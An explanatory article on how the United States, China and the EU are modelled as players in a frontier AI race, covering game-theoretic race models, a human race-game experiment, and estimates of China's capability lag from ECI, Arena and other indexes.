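# The United States, China and the European Union as actors in frontier AI development

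## What does it mean to treat the United States, China and the EU as players in AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these models, but much of the writing on the subject describes a contest between states. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the idea that a race is already under way has taken hold in the United States, and President Trump has put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

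Analysts usually treat the United States, China and the European Union as the competitors in frontier AI development. A *bloc* is one of these three considered as a single actor, including the firms under its jurisdiction.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

Companies train a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, a process that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs are useful. Running the finished model for customers also takes chips, and harder tasks take more. *Compute* is the computing power of these chips. Because companies use many kinds of chip, analysts measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power.

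The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia and a few other American firms design the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML makes almost all the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Governments take advantage of this dependence through *export controls*, which are limits on selling chips, chip-making machines or computing services to another country.

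Chips also need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and all of this costs money. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of how nations turn AI into power, says that a nation is limited by its skilled workforce, electricity, water and infrastructure, but can partly get around these limits by using foreign models and recruiting abroad. People are the hardest input to expand. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), points out that very few researchers can build a frontier model and that training each researcher takes roughly a decade. A rich company can hire them away from a competitor much faster than anyone can train new ones.

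Two terms for the distance between blocs are easy to confuse. The *capability lag* is the number of months one bloc takes to match another bloc's best model. Estimates often use the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score. The *capability gap*, written Δ, represents the leader's advantage in a mathematical model of a race. It has no natural unit, so anyone using it must first calibrate it by deciding how many months or how much compute one unit represents.

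A follower need not repeat all of the leader's work, because some of the leader's progress reaches rivals without their paying its full cost. This is called *spillover*. One route is publication. The developer of an *open-weight model* releases the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Another route is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese companies of using distillation to free-ride on their spending.

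The *winner's advantage*, W, is how much better it is to come first than second, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all). The *cost of lost control*, C, is the harm from an AI system that escapes human control, relative to the value of a safe win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses Δ, W and C as parameters in its model of a race to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant fields. The race is not for next year's best chatbot, which matters when using figures about today's models as inputs.

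### Where the three blocs come from

The picture of three blocs owes most to Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In an excerpt from her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, Bradford (2024) distinguishes three ways of governing the digital economy. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and the government is expected to intervene mainly for national security. The Chinese model is state-driven. The government wants technological dominance and control over what citizens say to each other, and it has used private technology companies for both. The European model is rights-driven, with regulators intervening to uphold fundamental rights and a fair marketplace.

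Bradford's models describe what each government tends to fall back on when its aims conflict. They allow for cases in which Washington overrides markets or the Chinese state lacks control. Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a long review of Bradford's book, agrees that the models should be judged by how well they describe these tendencies, but doubts that the American and European cases meet that standard. Huq also objects that Bradford's account leaves out most of the world, including India and all of Africa, and remarks that the EU is arguably not a great power if military capability is the test.

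A more basic problem with applying the three empires to AI development is that Bradford sorts jurisdictions by how they regulate, which indicates very little about what they can build. A bloc with a large market and strict rules could be an empire in Bradford's sense even if it had no frontier developers.

A separate argument for counting the EU as a player is based on chips. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that Europe has power because of the size of its market and because of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips. This gives the EU real leverage over others' progress in AI, but it does not make the EU a competitor to build the best model.

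Most formal models still have only two players, despite the three-bloc picture. Roussel and colleagues justify this choice in a footnote, on the grounds that the compute and talent superintelligence would require are immensely concentrated. They call the assumption a legitimate simplification under current circumstances but do not test it, and they list a version with more players as future work. Based on earlier modelling, they expect extra players to shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, but that expectation applies to players who join the race. If the EU enters as a regulator, or as the supplier of a machine that both leaders need, it changes the terms on which the other two compete and could either widen or narrow that range.

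Some writers avoid the problem by placing the EU among the *middle powers*, states or groups of states with real economic weight that do not build frontier AI at the leaders' scale. Segal, for example, calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, and lists the EU with the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea.

### One race or several?

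Another possibility is that the three blocs are competing for different things. Heather West, who leads the geotechnology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in an interview with Alex Kliment of GZERO that the United States wants the most capable models, China wants the widest use of its models around the world, and Europe wants to write the rules. She thinks each is winning the race it chose. American labs and the American government want to stay at the frontier, whatever it takes. China can accept being some months behind if its models are cheaper, easier for users to control and harder for a foreign government to cut off. The EU believes that clear responsibilities give companies room to grow.

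This explains much behaviour that would look odd in a single race, such as Chinese companies publishing models that were expensive to train. But the races are less separate than West's summary suggests. Chinese models spread because they are cheap and, in West's words, "largely as effective for most tasks". If they fell far enough behind American models, they would no longer be as effective, and users would have a reason to leave. China therefore has to keep pace with American models for its own to keep spreading.

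Späth instead separates the United States and China from everyone else. Those two are in a race where coming second is a loss that compounds. For other states, the sensible aim is to secure good terms of dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and models. That position is bearable because open-weight models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months, and such models suffice for most of what a state wants to do. Späth describes this pattern only as an observation about the recent past. If distillation stopped working, states that had built their plans on open models would be stranded.

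West and Späth agree that Europe is not racing for the best model. They disagree about China, and a modeller has to take a position because the answer determines the winner's advantage, W. If China can get most of what it wants from second place, W is low for China and it has little reason to take risks to overtake. If the disadvantage of being second would grow until China was subordinate, W is close to 1. Using the same W for both players therefore assumes that one of these views is right.

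The blocs may also not have settled on their goals. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* identifies three ideas of victory that were circulating in 2025: a decisive military advantage, dominance of a world market in which AI works rather like oil, and a sphere of influence held together by conditions on who may buy what. Its author, Leicht, saw people inside both great powers still arguing over which one to pursue, with American factions contending "from decision to decision". If Leicht is right, West's assignment of one goal to each bloc describes a tendency, much as Bradford's models do.

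### Can a bloc act as one?

All of these accounts use phrases like "China wants" or "the EU decides". Game theory turns this way of speaking into an assumption that each player has one set of preferences and acts on them rationally. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explicitly assumes, without arguing for it, that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence, because people who want to race assume the same and the paper aims to refute them on their own terms. This is a fair way to challenge their argument, but it gives no reason to think that real governments behave like this.

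The assumption hides several layers:

- **Firms.** They train the models and own most of the compute. By Späth's figures the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.
- **Ministries and agencies.** In the United States, the Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments all enforce parts of the rules on cross-border data flows.
- **US states and Chinese local governments.** Colorado passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 that, as Huq notes, resembled the EU's AI Act more than the White House's own approach. *Techno-Federalism* (2025) treats both the American and the Chinese side of the race as an interplay of central, local and market power.
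- **EU member states.** The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so Europe's best card is in The Hague and not in Brussels, and Washington has pressed the Dutch on how to play it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) offers the best defence of treating a government as a stand-in for its firms. It argues that governments can buy what companies make, and that the two may grow closer over time. Even where the ties are loose, a rival may believe they are tight and act on that belief. The paper gives the example of Chinese military researchers who read the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power. The argument is convincing for the paper's own question, whether a rival would fear the United States enough to attack, because the answer depends on the rival's perception.

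The single-actor assumption is less convincing when the question is who could slow down a training run. Segal describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk while US forces were using its model in operations against Iran. A single actor with one set of preferences would not work against itself in this way. Segal describes the Communist Party as clearly in command in China, even though its interests and those of the technology firms do not always coincide. The assumption therefore fits China better than the United States. It probably fits the EU worst, because Bradford and colleagues expect the EU to keep relying largely on national measures while it works toward a common strategy.

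A model that leaves out domestic politics and commercial interests may overstate or understate how hard each side will race. Bradford and colleagues think these forces act as brakes, so leaving them out overstates it. Roussel and colleagues worry that a ruling party may choose what helps it at the next election over what serves the country in the long run. Such choices could just as well speed up a race.

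### Where the border runs

Google DeepMind also shows why it matters how analysts define a bloc's boundaries. The company is based in London, which Späth describes as one of the densest concentrations of frontier research outside the United States. London has been outside the EU since Brexit, and DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet. An analyst who defines Europe by geography would count DeepMind as European, one who uses the EU's legal borders would exclude it, and one who goes by ownership would count it as American. This problem especially affects comparisons of research talent, because they often group the EU and the United Kingdom together.

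Chips can be assigned to a bloc by location, ownership or use. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Frankfurt and rents it to a French AI developer, the chips are European by location, American by ownership and European by use. The government where the chips are located can inspect the building or switch off its electricity. The owner chooses the customers, and its home government can put pressure on that choice. The user improves its models. A Chinese developer that rents servers in a third country uses chips that a count of machines in China would miss, which is why export controls can extend to computing services as well as hardware. A bloc's share of the world's compute therefore depends heavily on whether chips are counted by location, ownership or use.

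The same goes for people. Späth observes that many European-trained researchers end up working for American firms, so a headcount by training flatters Europe.

### What a modeller has to ask

Before a bloc can become a player in a model, someone has to answer questions like these about it:

- Is it trying to build the best models at all, or does it want something that a follower can have too?
- How far is its best model from the leader's, and is the distance growing?
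- How much compute can its own developers really use, and who could take it away from them?
- How much of the leader's progress reaches it cheaply?
- What would it lose by coming second, and do the people in charge see it that way?
- How much harm do they expect from an AI system that nobody controls, including one that a rival built?
- Who can start, speed up or stop a training run, and who can overrule them?
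- What can the bloc do to the progress of the others without building anything itself?
- If it promised to slow down, could anyone else tell whether it had?

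## How do models of an AI race describe a player?

A formal model reduces a player to a few numbers and a rule for choosing. Usually, each player picks the option with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. When no player could do better by changing its own choice alone, the choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, and most modellers expect a race to settle there. The numbers differ considerably between models, and they determine which facts about a bloc matter.

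### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the model on which much of the later work builds. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

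A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A government could have high enmity even towards a rival it likes, if second place is worth very little. Enmity therefore plays the same role as the winner's advantage, W, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, who also allow the loss from a disaster to exceed the gain from a win.

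How careful can the leader be if everyone knows everyone's capability? Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to make up the difference by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ, because that is the probability that its AI works. If it stands aside, the leader wins and the second team can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

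s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest level that keeps it ahead of the second team, because a lower level would add risk for no gain. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be totally safe.

If the leader has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried for 0.6 instead, the second team could win with safety just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be just under 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it stood aside, so it would race. Halving enmity to 0.25 or doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

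Δ in this model has the same units as safety, so a lead of 1 equals what a team would lose by going from no precautions to full precautions. To convert a lead in months into Δ, the modeller also needs to know how many months of delay full precautions would cause. If they caused a year's delay, a three-month lead would mean Δ = 0.25.

Enmity can also change. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge by the winner to give part of its prize to good causes. If each competitor pledges half, and the losers value those causes as highly as winning, effective enmity halves. Bova and colleagues had companies in mind, and they admit that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings to enforce the pledge. Enforcing it against a state would be even harder.

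### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average risk of disaster for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these results when enmity is 1 and µ is 2, meaning that the largest possible difference in capability is twice what total safety costs:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
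| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When nobody knows any team's capability, extra teams raise the risk because a team bears the added risk from its carelessness only if it wins. Each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. A small cut in precautions improves a team's chances by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with more rivals, the team wins and bears the extra risk less often. When everyone knows every team's capability, extra teams raise the risk because the top two are likely to be close in capability, which leaves the leader little room for caution.

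More knowledge raises the risk because teams that do not know where they stand all choose the same moderate level of safety. When they can see the scores, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 6, the formulas give a risk of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that when enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

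### How much luck decides

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker group sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the trade-off between safety and speed but make victory a matter of probability. If one of two states has a lead of d after subtracting its precautions, its chance of winning is

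1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model returns to the certainty that Armstrong and colleagues assumed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when inventors must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. Frontier AI could be either, depending on whether superintelligence comes from larger versions of today's models or needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

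More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because a small cut in precautions raises the chance of winning by more. States that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, so the earlier warning about too much information applies much less widely. The finding also fits their account of the Manhattan Project, in which the scientists hurried because the Americans were unsure how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

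In the simpler model, the loser's carelessness cannot cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined what happens if it can. The more the loser affects overall safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state gets some benefit from the other's precautions without taking them itself. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a developer in second place could cause a catastrophe with its own AI system.

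A longer lead does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe conclude that a laggard avoids a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same work as also showing that a larger gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger gap always reduces the risk. Anyone who argues that a race is safe because of the size of the lead is therefore also making an assumption about enmity.

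### Paying a laggard to stay out

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each player chooses its precautions only once, so players cannot make a bargain and punish whoever breaks it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states that each have a stock of AI knowledge and decide in every period whether to fund more research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Until then, a state also benefits from ordinary discoveries, and benefits more if the other state lacks them.

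Such states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets knowledge without doing the research, the leader is certain to finish first, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether the leader and the laggard agree to a deal depends on the gap between them. The laggard prefers to race if it has a good chance of catching up, and the leader sees no need to share its discoveries if the laggard is too far behind to threaten it. In one numerical case from Stafford and Trager, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this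 the Goldilocks effect. If ordinary AI is worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up even without a deal.

Higher stakes can make a bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty per period from 4 to 1 in the same example, the deal failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

If the leader pays the laggard money to stay out of the race, the gap between them keeps growing until the laggard could no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money at the start. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the gap stays constant, so the laggard can always threaten to return to the race. Stafford and Trager found cases in which a knowledge-sharing deal survives even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for example when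 transformative AI is a long way off or failures are very harmful. In other cases, the leader would never agree to the deal because it expects that the laggard would cheat.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on that access before they signed. Stafford and Trager acknowledge problems with the comparison. One historian denies that the United States meant the treaty as such a bargain, and some studies found that civilian nuclear help made states more likely to seek weapons. The bomb also already existed, so the states that signed were not giving up a chance to be the first to build it.

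Another difficulty with AI is that a leader can trade only the knowledge that the laggard cannot get otherwise. If the laggard already gets much of the leader's progress through open-weight models and distillation, the leader has less to offer. Spillover therefore affects both how quickly the laggard catches up and what the two sides can bargain over.

### Short races, long races and getting caught

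In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of players that copy whichever strategy seems to earn more, rather than assuming that players calculate their best choice. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. A player that skips the rules saves money and moves v times as fast, but runs a risk, r, of a setback that wipes out its gains. At each step, others may also find out that it skipped the rules, in which case it loses its earnings for that step.

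In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything players earn along the way. Two unsafe developers reach and share the prize v times as fast as two safe ones, but they have a probability r of losing it to a setback. On average, they therefore earn v(1 − r) times as much per unit of time. Both are better off if both are safe when v(1 − r) is less than 1, that is, when r > 1 − 1/v.

For safety to spread by imitation, the risk r has to be higher than that. If developers meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often, a safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it v times as fast. Safety therefore spreads only if 3v(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3v).

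If skipping the rules makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the setback risk is above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development takes over even though the players would be better off if all were safe, so Han and colleagues see a need for regulation there. Below 33%, they think regulation would do harm because fast, unsafe development benefits the players as a group. But their measure of welfare counts only the players. If a disaster also hurt everyone else, unsafe development would be beneficial over a smaller range of risks.

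In a long race, players care more about what they earn at each step. There is again a middle range in which individual and collective interests differ, but here players are more cautious than is good for them as a group. The chance of being found out also matters much more than in a short race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates the condition under which it is better for everyone to be safe. With the costs and benefits that Han and colleagues used, the setback risk has to exceed 50% if unsafe work is never discovered, but only 33% if there is an even chance of discovery at each step. In a short race, discovery hardly changes anything because one step's earnings are trivial next to the prize. To deter cheating there, a penalty would have to put the prize itself at risk.

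None of these models allows the players to disagree about which kind of race they are in, although two blocs could. One government might expect superintelligence within a few years and believe it is in a short race, while another expects steady commercial gains and believes it is in a long one.

Cimpeanu and colleagues let players differ in how many rivals they face. They found that unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few players had many connections and most had few, and suggested that regulators could concentrate on the well-connected minority. This finding may well apply to AI companies, but two or three blocs are too few to form much of a network.

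### What people did in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.

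A Safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

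From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. At 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

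The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In a regression that accounted for race position and the player's own last move, the odds of an Unsafe choice more than doubled after the rival had chosen Unsafe. People who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the most detailed regression, if both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead went with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) in a version that left out first-round choices. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds of an Unsafe choice rose with the player's lead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and they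 describe them as associations, not causes.

The rules of the game may also explain part of the result. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played the same race, notes that a player who finishes behind never faces the setback, however reckless it was. Unsafe choices therefore harm a trailing player only if it catches up. People who were behind may have taken risks because they had little to lose, not because they were afraid of losing.

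These players resemble states only loosely. Each was one person with two minutes to decide and a few pounds at stake. Players could see exactly what their rival had done but could not negotiate. One player's setback never harmed the other, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is a disaster that harms everyone. A government also has to find out what its rival is doing and get its own companies and agencies to comply with its decisions. The experiment does not provide figures for any bloc, but it gives modellers some reason to let a player's caution depend on what its rival has just done, which a model with a single round of choices cannot do.

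### What a modeller would have to measure

One modelling choice that can determine the result before anyone looks at evidence is whether the players are identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two states with the same characteristics, and lists among its limitations that private companies and smaller states may also be players. Identical players simplify the mathematics, but the United States and China may differ in how much they fear coming second.

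Models also differ in whether a player's goals include avoiding disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's national security payoff as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. The formula has no term for disaster. If safety work slows a state down, pausing for it while the rival continues always lowers the state's payoff under this formula, however great the state believes the danger to be.

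Some parameters in the table are much easier to observe than others. Analysts can count chips and compare test scores, but they have to infer enmity and the harm from lost control from what leaders say and what they fund. The safety level is usually an output of the model, so evidence about it is more useful for checking the model than for setting it up.

| Parameter | What it does in the models | Observable facts that could set it |
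|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | Limits how careful the leader can be, and affects whether a laggard accepts a deal | Capability lag in months, ECI scores, compute that each bloc's developers can use |
| Cost of safety, or speed gained by skipping it, v | Converts a lead into room for precautions | Time and compute that developers spend on safety tests, length of past delays for safety reasons |
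| Safety level, s | Determines the chance that the winner causes a disaster | Release decisions, pauses, published safety tests |
| Enmity, e, or winner's advantage, W | Sets how much risk a player accepts to avoid coming second | Official strategies, spending on catching up, what followers earn from weaker models |
| Cost of lost control, C | Makes restraint more attractive | Leaders' statements, spending on safety research, binding limits on dangerous systems |
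| Decisiveness, m | Sets how reliably a lead becomes a victory | How often the developer with the most compute has the best model, how often the lead changes hands |
| Knowledge of rivals | Can calm a race or intensify it, depending on the gap and on decisiveness | Independent model tests, secrecy of leading projects, errors in past estimates of rivals' progress |
| Number of players, n | Usually raises the risk | Number of developers near the frontier, and how far governments control them |
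| Value of ordinary AI progress | Gives a distant laggard a reason to keep going | Revenue and productivity gains from existing models |
| Length of the race | Decides whether the final prize outweighs earnings along the way | Trends in capability, forecasts by each bloc's officials and developers |
| Setback risk, r, and who suffers | Makes skipping precautions less attractive, especially if the harm falls on the careless developer | Accident records, liability rules, evidence on how far harm would spread |
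| Chance of being found out | Deters unsafe work, mainly in long races | Audits, inspections, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
| Spillover | Narrows the gap and leaves the leader less to trade | Open-weight releases, evidence of distillation, movement of researchers |

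## How far apart are the best American, Chinese and European models?

Published estimates of China's capability lag in 2026 ranged from about six weeks to nine months. Most of the spread comes from which tests analysts count and how they convert score differences into time.

### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows for the fact that some benchmarks are harder than others. Epoch gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that

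expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises above that point. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that did not take the same tests. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025.

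Epoch AI measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and counting the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. It then averages the results.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points in the scores that Epoch AI published later that spring. GPT-5 has 150, and the next big American advance was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore matched the American frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro, which put it five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and by 28 May it was over six months. It falls when a better model does appear, so estimates made just after a Chinese launch give the lowest figures.

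Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The calculation covers models released through December 2025. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch found that no later model has led for much more than three months. The 14-month figure therefore reflects one unusually long American lead and is a poor guide to the present.

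Small revisions to the scores of existing models can change the lag by months. In Epoch's earlier table, the best Chinese score on 1 December 2025 was 145.3, more than a point below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. Counting from o3's release, the lag was seven and a half months. In the later table, the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December, rose from 144.6 to 146.5, within a point of the revised scores for both o3 and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). The lag may then be counted only from GPT-5's release in August, which would make it just under four months.

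Epoch's newer calculation covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. It is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and frontier American models are closed. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average. For this estimate, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the simulations it ran to allow for measurement error. The lag was six months when Epoch required a higher score outright.

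The average gap in the same data is 8 ECI points. The best American score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month, so 8 points represent about seven months of progress. Four, six and seven months are all fair estimates from the same scores. The four-month estimate is the most favorable to the follower because it counts any model that might have caught up as having done so.

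### Looking back and looking forward

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and restarted the argument over whether China had caught up. Across the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the list included no tests of cyber skills, biology or long documents, and little serious mathematics.

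Epoch had not yet given Kimi K3 a score, so scaling01 calculated one from the available results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score put K3 between American models from February and March 2026, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's best models gave a lag of about six months. These are one commentator's preliminary figures, but they agree with what Epoch's rule gives for Kimi K2.6.

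All the estimates so far look backwards, measuring how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. To estimate it, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, and estimated its ECI at 161. The Chinese trend reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reach it a little under nine months after the launch. The forecast assumes that these trends continue, so it is less certain than the backward-looking figure.

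The difference matters because American breakthroughs hardly change the backward-looking lag. If an American company released a far stronger model tomorrow, the best Chinese model would still match the same older American one, so the backward-looking lag would stay the same while the forward-looking lag would increase sharply. A leader that wants to know how long it could pause without losing its lead needs the forward-looking figure.

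### Why voters hardly notice the difference

Stanford University's AI Index gives a much smaller figure. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena. Arena is a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

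The percentage means very little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no vote would change, but the American lead would shrink from 2.7% to about 1.6%. The difference in points is more informative. On the usual chess scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a lead of 39 points, the American model should win about 56% of the votes. In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points, which corresponds to about 85%, so Chinese models have become much harder to tell apart from American ones.

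But a small lead in votes can take a long time to close if ratings rise slowly. A lead of 39 points or 2.7% implies that the top American model had about 1,480 points. GPT-4 had a little over 1,300 in May 2023, so the best American rating rose by about five points a month. At that pace, 39 points equal seven or eight months of progress. This calculation is rough, because it assumes that Arena's scale stayed the same for almost three years, but it resolves the apparent conflict with Epoch. People mostly ask chatbots for things that both models can do, so the hard tasks on which the models differ make up a small share of the votes.

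### The Artificial Analysis index

Kimi K3 looked closest to the frontier on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave it 57 points, third behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). From these scores, scaling01 calculated that it lagged the frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months, or by just under three months using fitted trends.

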